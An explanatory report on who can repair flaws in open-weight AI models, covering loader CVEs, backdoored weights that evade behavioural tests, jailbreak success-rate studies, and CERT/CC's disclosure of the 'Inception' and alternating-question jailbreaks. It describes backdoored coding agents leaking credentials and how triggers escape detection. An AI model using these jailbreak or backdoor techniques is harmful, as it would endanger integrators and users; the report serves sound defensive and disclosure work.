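# Who patches a vulnerability in an open-weight AI model

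## How disclosure works, and what changes when a model is downloaded

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the numbers set during training, are available for anyone to download and run. With a hosted model, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, the weights stay on the company's servers and customers send in requests. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists four Chinese models, GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8, among the capable open-weight models. Some open-weight models need specialised hardware, while others run on a personal device. The developer of an open-weight model is the organisation that trained it and released the weights. An integrator is an organisation that builds a product or an internal system on a model it did not train.

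Models have security flaws, as all software does. Researchers and companies have a routine for handling flaws in ordinary software, but it depends on one organisation being able to repair the product and get the repair to the people who run it. This isn't possible once thousands of integrators have copied a model's weights, because the developer may be able to make a repair but can't install it in their copies.

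### One ordinary bug, from discovery to update

Suppose a researcher finds that a popular library for opening image files mishandles one kind of malformed picture. Anyone who sends such a picture to a program built on the library can run their own code on the machine. This flaw is a vulnerability, which *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) defines as any set of conditions or behaviours that allows a security policy, written or unwritten, to be violated. CERT/CC, the centre at Carnegie Mellon University that produced the guide, has coordinated the handling of vulnerabilities since 1988, and its guide supplies most of the vocabulary.

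The researcher is the finder, and she is also the reporter when she writes to the library's maintainers. The maintainers are the vendor, a term CERT/CC applies even to a single volunteer. Everyone who runs a program containing the library, and will have to update it, is a deployer.

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a researcher who finds a bug tells the vendor privately and suggests a date for publication. Publishing everything at once would help attackers before anyone had a defence, and keeping quiet would mean hoping that nobody else finds the bug. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* describes how the two sides negotiate a timeline and publish jointly when it runs out. If they cannot agree, she may publish in full anyway. The period of secrecy is called the embargo. CERT/CC warns that every extra party and every extra week makes a leak more likely, that someone else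 may find the bug, and that signs of real attacks are usually a reason to publish earlier.

During the embargo, the vendor reproduces the bug, ranks it against other work and prepares a fix. HackerOne's *Your TL;DR Summary of The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* gives the usual order: isolate the fault in the code, change the code, then test, package and distribute the change. For volunteer projects, OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* adds a private place to develop the patch and an embargo list of organisations to be told about the bug before the public. If dozens of companies have built the library into their products, a coordinator such as CERT/CC may step in to pass the report to all of them and hold them to the same disclosure date.

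On that date the vendor releases the new version with an advisory, a notice that describes the problem, the affected versions and the fix. The advisory usually has a CVE ID, the standard public identifier for a vulnerability. The advisory matters about as much as the fix itself, because deployers are far less likely to install a fix released without one.

Releasing a fix does not by itself make any deployer safer. CERT/CC treats the vendor's release as a step in the middle of the process because deployers still have to install the fix, and if they don't, "the rest of the exercise is futile". The work deployers do after publication is called vulnerability management, and much of the difficulty with open-weight models lies there.

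Deployers can apply a fix or a mitigation. A fix removes the vulnerability, as when the new version of the library checks the picture's dimensions before copying it into memory. A mitigation leaves the vulnerability in place but makes it harder to reach or less harmful. For example, a mail server might reject that image format, or the program might open pictures in an isolated process that has no access to the rest of the system. Mitigations are legitimate, and CERT/CC expects vendors to supply workarounds as well as patches. But the deployer has to keep a mitigation running, and an attacker who gets around it can still exploit the vulnerability. With AI models, the two are easy to confuse because a filter in front of a model can make it look fixed when its weights haven't changed.

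### What a weights file is, and how it reaches a product

A weights file is a very large table of numbers, often billions of them, and does nothing by itself. Before it can answer a question, an integrator needs several other pieces:

- a configuration file, which describes the shape of the network that the numbers belong to;
- loading code, which reads the files and rebuilds the network in memory;
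- serving software, which takes in requests, runs the computation and sends back the output;
- the application, which wraps the user's question in instructions, connects the model to documents or tools, and may filter what goes in and out.

Different people write these pieces. Loading code comes from a small number of shared libraries. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) analyses metadata for some 2 million models, in which *transformers* is the most common Hugging Face library. The maintainers of a shared library can fix a bug in its loading code in much the same way as the bug in the image library. A flaw in the numbers can't be fixed that way, because there is no faulty line to find and change.

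The weights usually pass through a hub, a site that stores and distributes model files. The largest is Hugging Face, which keeps each model in a repository with a version history and a model card describing the model's limitations and biases. In the simplest case, the developer uploads the weights and the integrator downloads them.

Often, though, users download a model that someone other than the original developer has modified. That person may have fine-tuned it (trained it further on other data), merged it with another model, or quantised it (stored the numbers at lower precision so that the model fits on a smaller machine). The modified version, called a derived model, sits in that person's own repository. Hugging Face (2026) wrote in its spring report that individuals and small collectives who do this work "now steer a meaningful portion of what typical users can run". One such account,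 Unsloth, republishes other developers' models in quantised and ready-to-tune form. It ranks third among the sources from which others derive models, according to Hugging Face figures quoted by Constellation Research. Longpre and colleagues (2025) found in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that 7% of downloads from the hub go to models at least two derivations away from the original.

An integrator can also pay a company that runs open models on its own servers instead of downloading the files. Such a host can replace a flawed model for all its customers at once, as the developer of a closed model can, but it has no control over copies elsewhere. *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*, by 龙玥, reports that open models handled nearly a third of AI requests in June 2026 on Vercel, a platform for web applications, which gives some idea of how much live applications use them.

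The number of copies in use is unknown. Hugging Face's latest figures, reported in 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), are more than 3 million public models on the hub and more than 170,000 models derived from Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Alibaba's own count was already above 300,000. The counts may differ partly because they define derivatives differently. In the spring, Hugging Face counted 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or over 200,000 if it included every model with a Qwen tag.

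Download figures are larger, but they don't count installations or even copies. Alibaba's models passed 3 billion downloads in six months, according to the same Fortune article. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the hub counts every web request for certain files, by default just the small configuration file, and includes requests that check a file without fetching it. An automated test that checks for the model a hundred times a day can therefore add a hundred downloads a day, while a company that fetches the weights once and installs them on a thousand servers may add one. The figures do support the weaker conclusion that use is concentrated. The 200 most popular models account for 49.6% of all downloads, so a flaw in one of them could affect many integrators.

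### The same flaw in two places

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safety training should make it refuse. Suppose a finder discovers a string of characters that jailbreaks one particular model when added to almost any request.

If the model is hosted, the company that runs it can put a filter in front of it the same day. It can also search its request logs for the string and suspend the accounts that have used it. Later it can train the model to resist the string, put the new version at the same web address and shut the old one down, without customers having to install anything. CERT/CC has observed that providers of online services can often get a patch to most customers quickly, while installed software lags because someone at each site has to act. Whatever remedy the company has reaches everyone, but a hosted model may still be vulnerable to the next string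 that somebody finds.

If the model is open-weight, the developer can do the same retraining and upload the result. But developers lose control once they publish the weights, as Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. The first problem is that they don't know whom to warn. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* offers paying organisations daily download totals that don't distinguish between users. A more expensive add-on lists each request with its country, the software that made it and a scrambled user ID or network address that the developer cannot turn back into a name. Gated models are an exception, because the rules in Hugging Face's *Gated models* require each downloader to share a username and an email address. But Hugging Face grants access to individuals, not their employers, so the developer may hold the address of an engineer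 who has since changed jobs.

The developer's records also don't cover copies that people downloaded from someone else. A small but well-documented example is Darwin Family, a set of models built by merging existing ones. *Darwin Family* (2026), the paper that introduced them, reports that by April 2026 the official repositories had about 33,000 downloads and third-party versions had about 63,600. If those counts are roughly right, the developer has no record of about two in three downloads and would mostly have to guess whom to put on an embargo list.

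The developer also cannot push a repair to copies that have already been downloaded. A new upload reaches only those who download the model afterward. An integrator that already has the model must learn of the new version, download it, check that its product still works and replace the files. If it has fine-tuned the old weights, it has more work to do. Replacing files is much easier than repairing the embedded devices that CERT/CC puts at the slow end of its scale, which can require new hardware, but someone still has to decide to do it. Hugging Face's spring report puts the average period of active interest in an open model at about six weeks. That figure measures attention rather than deployment, but it suggests that few people will read a warning posted on a model's page six months after release.

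The developer also can't see attacks, because the hub's logs record only who downloaded the files and the prompts stay on the integrators' machines. It therefore lacks the evidence that, in the ordinary process, leads a vendor to stop waiting and publish. An integrator may see the string in its own logs, if it keeps logs and knows what to look for.

Finally, the developer cannot withdraw the old version. It can delete its own repository, but copies remain on other people's disks, and derived models remain in other people's repositories. How much this matters depends on who the attacker is. If strangers are typing the string into an integrator's customer-service assistant, the integrator wants the repair and will be safer once it has installed it. If the attacker runs the model at home to get the forbidden answers, he can keep using the old file, and the repair won't affect him. People arguing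 about whether anyone can "patch" an open-weight model misunderstand each other when they have different cases in mind.

### What defenders gain

In exchange, integrators get more control than customers of a hosted model have. They can attack their own copy as often as they like, without permission or usage limits, and examine its internal computations as they do. They can train the flaw out themselves or hire someone to do it. They can also keep a version they have tested for as long as they want, whereas a hosted model may change while customers are using it. If the developer of an open-weight model decides that a flaw is not worth repairing, or goes out of business, any competent outsider can make and publish a repaired version. Customers of a hosted model whose developer won't repair a flaw can filter their own traffic or leave.

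This freedom is limited in practice. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the sixteen notable open releases it checked came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI asks for. Without that recipe, defenders can watch a model misbehave but often cannot trace the behaviour to the training examples that caused it or rebuild the model without them, while attackers can practise on the same file.

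### Who can repair, who is told, who must act

In the image library example, the vendor made the fix, deployers learned of it from the advisory, and each deployer only had to update. With an open-weight model, these steps no longer follow from one another.

Several parties can repair a flaw in an open-weight model, and each has something the others lack. The developer has the training data and the expertise, the integrator has the running copy, a hosting company has its customers' traffic, and the maker of a derived model has a version that nobody else maintains. Most of the lists needed to notify them of the flaw do not exist. This problem is older than AI, and CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* has an entry for vulnerabilities that affect "unknown downstream vendors". Any obligation to repair the model comes from licences, contracts or law, not from being able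 to repair it or knowing that it needs repair.

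## Where the flaw can lie: loading code, altered weights or trained behaviour

Who can repair a flaw in an open-weight model depends first on where the flaw is. It may be in the software that reads the weights. Someone may have tampered with the weights after the developer released them. Or the weights may be as the developer intended, with a weakness that comes from the way developers train models. An integrator can see the same symptom in each case, such as a coding assistant that leaks passwords, so it has to find the cause before looking for a repair.

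### Bugs in the code that loads or serves weights

vLLM is an open-source program that loads a model's weights and answers requests with them. In June 2026 it became the subject of CVE-2026-41523. According to the US government's National Vulnerability Database, or NVD, an attacker could publish a malicious model on Hugging Face and run any code he liked on a vLLM server that loaded it. He needed no account on the server. The official CVE entry, MITRE's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026), has the same description.

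The cause was a security check written as an assert statement. The check guarded the step in which vLLM, while loading a model, loads the activation function, a simple calculation that the network applies between layers. Python programmers mostly use assert statements to catch their own errors during development, and Python's optimised mode skips them all, so a server running in that mode never ran the check. Version 0.22.0 fixes the bug.

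People find bugs like this by reading code. GitLab's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026), an advisory dated 16 June, links to the code fix and to a report on huntr, a site that pays people for finding bugs in AI software. An integrator only has to check which version of vLLM it runs and whether it uses optimised mode, and doesn't have to test any model.

Many integrators get vLLM inside another company's product, though, and have to wait for that company to supply a fix. Red Hat, for example, builds vLLM into several products. Its tracking entry, *CVE-2026-41523 vllm* (2026), opened on 22 June with a high severity rating and was still marked "new" on 26 June. On 7 July the NVD record gained links to two Red Hat updates and a list of repaired builds for one product, Red Hat AI Inference Server 3.2, but it still listed Enterprise Linux AI 3 and OpenShift AI as affected. These changes came three weeks after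 GitLab's advisory, an ordinary delay for a software supply chain.

The second case concerns PyTorch, a library that many developers use to build and load models. A PyTorch model file can contain both numbers and instructions for rebuilding objects in memory, so opening a stranger's file could run the stranger's code. PyTorch therefore offered a restricted loading option called "weights_only". In a report reproduced in Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2025-32434 torch*, the finder noted that PyTorch's own documentation treated this option as safe. The finder showed that a malicious file could run commands even with the option on.

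NVD's *CVE-2025-32434 Detail* (2025) lists PyTorch versions up to 2.5.1 as vulnerable and 2.6.0 as patched. GitHub, which assigned the ID, scored the severity at 9.3 out of 10. MITRE's *PyTorch* (2025) shows that GitHub reserved the ID on 8 April 2025 and published the record on 18 April. Until they updated, integrators who had followed the documentation were as exposed as those who hadn't.

In both cases the maintainers removed the bug completely. The fixes don't change the weights, so an integrator that has fine-tuned a model keeps its work and usually has to update only the software. As with other software, some servers never get updated, and an update doesn't remove an attacker who got in before it.

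### Weights that someone has altered

Patching the loader does not protect against weights that load properly and misbehave later. The usual worry is a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. *How abliterated models can get you pwned*, published in October 2026 by the security company ProjectDiscovery, describes how cheaply a backdoor can be made.

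ProjectDiscovery started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an Alibaba model with 7.6 billion parameters that could already generate requests for surrounding software to run commands. The company fine-tuned it on 625 examples, 125 of which trained the backdoor. The work took about two and a half hours on one rented GPU, and the company puts the total cost at under $50. It then ran the model in Codex CLI, an OpenAI coding agent that lets a model run commands on a programmer's machine. The model issued the attacker's command in all 50 tests with the trigger and behaved correctly in all 50 tests without it. In the demonstration, the project's credentials left the machine.

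Fifty successes in fifty trials are still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 6%, which would matter little to an attacker. Earlier trials on a 1.5-billion-parameter model suggest that the hidden behaviour needs very little malicious training data. When one training example in a hundred was malicious, the trigger worked 75 to 98% of the time across three runs, while accuracy on normal requests stayed at 99% or better. The altered weights contained only the web address of a harmful program, not the program itself, so whoever controls the address can change what the attack does long after an integrator has tested and approved the model.

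ProjectDiscovery sells security testing and has an interest in alarming people, but others have similar results. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* reports that one small fine-tune per model put the same backdoor in five open models of different designs. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes poisoned datasets, as well as poisoned models, that lead coding agents to run malicious code. An integrator can therefore start from a clean model and unknowingly plant a backdoor by fine-tuning on a stranger's data.

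Some people openly alter a model to remove its ability to refuse, and others download these "abliterated" models for that reason. CTC Sentinel (2026) reports on a counter-terrorism benchmark in which such models had almost no guardrails left. Their users don't want the guardrails restored, but ProjectDiscovery is concerned that these users are also trusting an unknown editor with everything else in the file.

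In *BadEngram*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) hid a backdoor in a model's built-in memory, a component found in some recent models but few older ones. The memory consists of large tables of learned values, which the model looks up using short sequences from the input. A gate then sets how strongly each retrieved value affects the rest of the calculation. They altered only the memory's parameters, so a check limited to the rest of the network, the backbone, would have found nothing wrong.

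They began with a model built only to choose among five tools. It had 14.2 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. With the trigger present, it picked the attacker's chosen tool 96.6% of the time. It did so on only 0.1% of matching inputs without the trigger, and its accuracy on ordinary inputs was 99.6%. Because the model was so small, they could also test the cause. When they restored the original memory values, or closed the gate where the trigger occurred, the attack's success rate fell to 0.32% or less, although the backbone could still read the trigger.

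The larger experiment used Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a 176-billion-parameter model released in August 2026. The backdoor switched off refusals and required changing 0.019% of the parameters. Fogel and colleagues tested it on two standard collections of harmful requests, HarmBench and AdvBench, training a separate version for each. With the trigger, the model gave harmful answers to 47.8% of 115 HarmBench requests and 64.0% of 50 AdvBench requests. Without it, the rates were 0.9% and zero. The original model's rate on HarmBench was 1.7%, a difference of one request, so the tampered model looked marginally safer when the trigger was absent.

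This backdoor is much less reliable than ProjectDiscovery's, and the samples are small. A second trigger reached 67.0% on HarmBench, so the rate probably depends on details of the attack. The backdoor would mainly be useful against someone else's deployment, since an attacker with their own copy can remove the refusals directly.

#### Why tests miss the trigger

A behavioural test, which gives the model inputs and examines its outputs, can catch a backdoor only if the trigger appears during the test, and the attacker will have chosen one that testers are unlikely to use. If one test prompt in a million contains the trigger, the chance of missing it in *n* prompts is (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ, or about 99% for 10,000 prompts. Fogel and colleagues checked that their trigger appeared nowhere in either benchmark, so running both in full would not have revealed the backdoor.

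Searching for odd strings doesn't work against the backdoors AISLE trained, because they respond to a concept that the model infers from many small cues, not to a fixed phrase. The trigger may not be in the text at all. The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026) covers a demonstration in which the security firm CertiK exploits tiny differences in how chips do arithmetic. A laboratory testing the model on a chip the backdoor doesn't target could enter the right prompt and see nothing unusual.

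Comparing files works better. Fogel and colleagues wrote a program that checks a model's files against a list signed by the publisher, and it accepted the clean Qwen model and rejected the altered one. Microsoft and NVIDIA likewise tell companies to establish where a model came from before they test its behaviour, in joint guidance summarised in *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (Markovic, 2026). But a signature does not reveal a backdoor that was already there when the publisher signed. A derived model is also supposed to differ from the original, so a mismatch does not distinguish a backdoor from an honest fine-tune.

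#### Whether a backdoor can be removed

If a clean original exists, any integrator can remove the backdoor completely from its own copy by going back to the original. The hub can also take down the malicious repository. Removal is harder for an integrator that needs something the altered model does and the original doesn't. That integrator can repeat the fine-tuning on clean weights, if it has trustworthy data, or try to train the backdoor out.

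Training a backdoor out of a model may not work. Fogel and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Hubinger and others on backdoors that persist through safety training. One summary describes Huang and colleagues' *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics* (2026), a set of 115 experiments from August, as the first systematic study of removing backdoors from models that act as agents. Even with better training methods, a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't easily confirm that the backdoor is gone, for the same reason that the original tests missed it.

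### Weaknesses from ordinary training

A model can have a flaw that nobody planted, even when its weights are authentic and the software that loads them is fully patched. Developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests largely by training it on examples. The trained model has a strong tendency to refuse requests that resemble those examples, but the tendency is weaker for other harmful requests, which is where jailbreaks succeed. Testers look for these weaknesses by attacking the model many times, and they report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the unwanted behaviour.

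In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) at Cisco tested eight open-weight models with single-turn and multi-turn attacks. In the single-turn test, they sent each model 1,024 hostile prompts with no follow-up. In the multi-turn test, another model played the attacker in conversations that typically lasted five to ten turns, adapting to each reply with strategies such as role-play and gradual escalation. The multi-turn attacks succeeded far more often against nearly every model.

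| Model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | 21.97% | 92.78% |
| Meta Llama 3.3-70B-Instruct | 16.70% | 87.02% |
| Alibaba Qwen3-32B | 12.70% | 86.18% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 18.07% | 79.65% |
| Microsoft Phi-4 | 6.35% | 54.20% |
| Zhipu AI GLM-4.5-Air | 7.42% | 48.36% |
| OpenAI GPT-OSS-20b | 6.35% | 39.66% |
| Google Gemma-3-1B-IT | 15.33% | 25.86% |
| Average | 13.11% | 64.21% |

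A likely reason is the models' training data. *SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreak attacks and defences, notes that most safety training data consists of short, single-turn exchanges. A model that has seen few long conversations requiring a refusal in a later turn has had little chance to learn when to refuse in them.

The general finding is believable, but the exact figures are less reliable. The multi-turn test comprised 499 conversations across all the models, or about 62 each if Cisco spread them evenly. At that size, a rate near 50% is uncertain by about 12 percentage points either way, so the order of Phi-4 and GLM-4.5-Air means little. Sixty-two conversations are also far too few to cover the 480 combinations of 96 malicious aims and five strategies for each model. GPT-3.5 Turbo, already an old model in 2025, was both attacker and judge, and Chang and colleagues warn that its verdicts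 may include errors in both directions. Their headline claim that conversation makes attacks two to ten times as successful slightly overstates the ratios in the table, which range from 1.7 to 8.5.

Chang and colleagues' explanation of the ranking is weaker still. They credit Gemma's low multi-turn rate to Google's emphasis on safety, but Gemma was by far the smallest model, with about a billion parameters, and may have been too weak to follow the attacker's plan. They recommend comparing different sizes within one family, which would help settle this. They also tested the models without the filters that a real product might have, and Cisco sells such filters.

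Closed models also have this weakness. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 of them with a larger set of attacks, and multi-turn attacks succeeded between 7.89% and 88.30% of the time, depending on the model. Even models that resisted nearly all single-prompt attacks did worse in conversation. The attack success rate rose from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4 and from 2.19% to 11.16% for Claude Opus 4.5. Three Amazon models did better in conversation, so the pattern in the 2025 study is common but not universal.

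#### What has changed in 2026

Newer models from the open-weight developers refuse almost all plain harmful requests, but attacks can still make them comply. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) examined DeepSeek-V4-Pro for FAR.AI, a non-profit research group. The model refused every direct request for help with terrorism, cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, but complied 98 to 100% of the time under three kinds of attack that required little skill.

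One of those attacks was a jailbreak posted on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked unchanged on the new model in every domain. Struppek and colleagues attribute this to the nature of open-weight releases, since a developer can't patch deployed copies. But they ran their tests through DeepSeek's own online service. At least in this case, the flaw persisted even though DeepSeek could have filtered the publicly known text there at any time, or trained the new model against it.

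Six months later, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, found much the same in a later Kimi model. The model complied with 0.3% of harmful requests when asked directly and with up to 99.4% under attack. A company that tested either model with only direct requests before adopting it would have concluded it was very safe.

Comparing these figures with Cisco's doesn't show that open-weight models have got worse, because attack success rates depend on the requests, the number of attempts and the judge. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn attacks, allowed ten attempts and reported success above 88% on all five of its target models with one automated judge, but only above 78% with another. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) cites work arguing that rates from different papers are comparable only if the papers assume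 the same kind of attacker. The 2026 results do support the narrower conclusion that near-perfect refusal of direct requests is now common but is a poor guide to how a model behaves under attack.

The best-defended hosted models have become expensive to break. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack, and FAR.AI put the likely cost of finding a universal jailbreak above $14,000. Two other hosted models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each broke for under $300. FAR.AI attributes the strong results to layers of defence, which can include training to refuse, filters on inputs and outputs, and monitors that read a model's reasoning. Someone who downloads a model's weights gets the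 training to refuse but has to supply the other layers.

#### Whether training can remove the weakness

Retraining, by the developer or anyone else, can lower the success rate of known attacks, perhaps to nearly zero. No one has shown that it removes the weakness completely, because nobody can list all the inputs that might get round the retraining. Two hosted models withstood FAR.AI's attacks, but FAR.AI declines to call even these secure. When a developer announces that it has fixed a jailbreak, it is sensible to ask which attacks it tried afterwards and how often they worked.

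Repairing one model also leaves others exposed. In *SoK*'s tests, the attack that transferred best succeeded about 43% of the time on models other than the one it was made for. The maintainers of vLLM can fix a bug in it for everyone who uses their code, but a jailbreak may work on several companies' models, and each company would have to retrain its own.

| Where the flaw lies | Responsible party | Possible fix | Remaining risk |
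|---|---|---|---|
| Code that loads or serves weights | The software's maintainers, then companies that package it and integrators that run it | Install the repaired version; the weights stay the same | Servers that nobody updates, and intrusions that happened before the update |
| Weights altered on purpose | Whoever altered them; in practice, the integrator that installed them and the hub that distributes them | Return to clean original weights and repeat any fine-tuning with trusted data | Backdoors planted before signing, derived models without a clean equivalent, and copies still in circulation |
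| Behaviour from ordinary training | The developer, or anyone else able to retrain the model | Retraining lowers the success rate but has not removed the weakness; filters are a mitigation | New jailbreaks, old copies, and attackers who run the model themselves |

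## Reporting a flaw that many models and companies share

When one jailbreak works on several companies' models, somebody has to tell all of those companies. In the spring of 2025, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) did this for two jailbreaks and published a notice, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025, VU#667211). The notice includes the date CERT/CC notified each company and any statement the company sent back, so an outsider can follow the report from finder to vendor.

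### Two jailbreaks and seven companies

David Kuzsmar reported the first jailbreak, which he named "Inception". The attacker asks the model to imagine a fictional scenario, then a second scenario inside it in which the model acts as though it had no safety rules. Jacob Liddle reported the second, in which the attacker asks how the model should *not* answer a request, then asks it to answer normally, and moves back and forth between ordinary questions and forbidden ones. Almost the same wording worked on every affected service. Inception worked on ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral's assistant, and the second jailbreak worked on all of those except Meta AI. CERT/CC considered the jailbreaks low severity on their own, but was more worried that so many services had the same weakness.

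CERT/CC notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI on 6 March, 50 days before it published on 25 April. It notified Meta on 18 March, 38 days before publication, and X, the company it lists for Grok, on 8 April, 17 days before. Microsoft has no entry, although Copilot is on the list of affected services.

Six of the seven companies with an entry sent no statement for publication, and CERT/CC marked their status as unknown. DeepSeek replied on 27 March. The finder's example apparently contained what looked like internal parameters and a system prompt, the hidden instructions a company puts in front of every conversation. DeepSeek said the model had made these up, so nothing had leaked. It regarded the report as "a traditional jailbreak attack" rather than an "architectural-level vulnerability", and promised to keep improving the model's protections.

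The notice lists DeepSeek's status for Inception as "Not Affected", although CERT/CC's text names DeepSeek among the services on which Inception worked. It is likely that CERT/CC was recording that the attack got past the safety rules, while DeepSeek was denying that this amounted to a vulnerability. The machine-readable version of the notice can't record this distinction because CERT/CC supports only two values in it, "known affected" and "known not affected". An integrator that processes such notices automatically could easily conclude that DeepSeek's models had no problem.

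CERT/CC's only comment on repairs was that various vendors had provided statements and "have altered services to prevent the jailbreak". CERT/CC didn't name the vendors or say what they had altered, and its claim that vendors provided statements is hard to reconcile with six empty entries.

People running downloaded copies of a model could benefit from a company's fix if it had retrained the model and published the new weights, but not if it had only added a filter or changed its system prompt. DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral all release open weights, so their integrators needed to know which kind of fix each company had made, and they could not tell from the notice. CERT/CC had identified vendors and services but no model versions. An integrator running Llama 3.3 could learn that Inception had worked on Meta AI, but not whether it would work on its own copy or on a later release. To find out,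 the integrator would have had to reconstruct the attack from a short description and try it.

DeepSeek does act on reports about its own service. The security firm Wallarm found a jailbreak that extracted the system prompt from DeepSeek's chatbot. According to Wallarm, as reported by SC Media, DeepSeek has since dealt with it.

### Deciding what counts as a flaw

DeepSeek's reply was fairly reasonable. With ordinary software, the person reporting a flaw and the vendor can usually agree on whether the program does something it shouldn't. But a language model will give some bad answers however well its developer trained it, so one bad answer proves little. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) compares this to a spam filter. Everyone expects a spam filter to miss some messages, so a report of one missed message is of little use, while a repeatable method for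 getting past the filter is very useful.

They propose holding each developer to its own description of the model. The developer would publish an extended model card stating the model's intent (what it is for and how well it should perform) and its scope (its limits, including known problems the developer won't fix in the next year). Any unexpected behaviour outside that intent and scope would count as a flaw.

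The finder submits inputs, the outputs that the model should not have produced, and an argument that they contradict the model card. The developer first checks that the evidence matches the claim and then decides whether the behaviour contradicts the card. If it rejects the report because the finder picked an unrepresentative sample, the finder can appeal to an independent panel, which can ask the developer for private data to settle the dispute. After accepting a report, the developer keeps the examples and reruns them on later versions, since a problem that disappears from one version can return in the next.

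A weakness of this process is that the developer writes the card. Cattell and colleagues contrast Llama 2's extensive card with that of an early Mistral model, which they call too sparse for a process like theirs, though Mistral intended others to fine-tune the model and build it into larger systems. One of their sample scope statements covers a language model "with no protections" and puts prompt injections (hostile instructions inserted in the model's input) out of scope. A developer could honestly publish such a card, and a finder would then have nothing to report to the developer, however many integrators were exposed. Cattell and colleagues would partly fix this with a "common use" clause, which brings a widespread use into scope even if the developer never planned for it. But somebody would have to measure how common each use is, and nobody knows even how many copies of an open-weight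 model are running.

The process was tested at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024 on OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 participants submitted 200 flaw reports over two days and won $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool. The reviewers sent most reports back at the first check, typically because the participant had shown one bad answer rather than a systematic failure. To keep participants motivated, they introduced a $50 prize for an interesting single prompt, alongside $500 for a systematic failure. Participants then submitted so many single-prompt jailbreaks that the reviewers stopped paying for them at the end of the first day. One security engineer, frustrated by the rejections and the rule change, learned to document general failures and won $2,350.

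Many of the reports concerned WildGuard, a separate model that screens for harmful requests, and how the organisers had connected it to OLMo. When WildGuard flagged a request, the system prompted OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse, when it should have just returned a refusal. Correcting this was the job of whoever assembled the system, not of the people who trained OLMo. An integrator that combines a downloaded model with its own filters can make the same mistake, and a finder may then report it to the wrong organisation.

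When one participant at DEF CON showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it invented, the reviewers' immediate remedy was to amend the model card to rule out that use. McGregor and colleagues expect later versions of OLMo and WildGuard to benefit from the reports. Until then, the amended card helps only integrators who go back and read it. The trial left the independent panel largely untested, because the reviewers came from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, with volunteers helping participants argue their side.

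### What companies accept, and on what terms

Someone who finds a flaw also needs somewhere to report it. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found no reporting channel at 96 of them, or 36%. Among companies that supply models, only 8% had no channel, and about half mentioned AI vulnerabilities explicitly.

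However, vendors often exclude jailbreaks even where a reporting channel exists. Across the whole sample, up to August 2025, 11 vendors mentioned jailbreaks in their policies and only three accepted them. Vendors mentioned model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by querying it, ten times and accepted it nine times. Piao and colleagues think this is because extraction threatens the vendor's own intellectual property, which is hardly a concern for weights anyone can download.

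Companies give several reasons for excluding jailbreaks. Google says that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and that fully preventing jailbreaks may be infeasible. OpenAI argues that problems in a model are not standalone vulnerabilities that it can fix directly, and Meta excludes issues that researchers cannot reproduce consistently. These reasons have some merit. A company that paid for every working prompt would soon be in the position of the DEF CON reviewers, buying an endless supply of them. But Google's first reason doesn't account for users who want instructions for harming someone else.

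Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that people who find serious jailbreaks have no safe place to report them. Both have found such jailbreaks, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for OpenAI and other developers. By their account, in August 2026 only OpenAI and Anthropic offered concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks, while Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes.

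Google relies on reporting tools inside its products because, it says, such problems need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the tools and found no place to describe a method of attack rather than a single bad answer, and no promise of a reply. They also dispute Google's reason, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both sides may be right, since blocking one class of attack on a hosted service is much easier than removing the weakness that the next class will exploit. SpaceXAI instead provides an email address. Barton-Cooper wrote to it in October 2025 with evidence of a universal jailbreak, including redacted instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated response.

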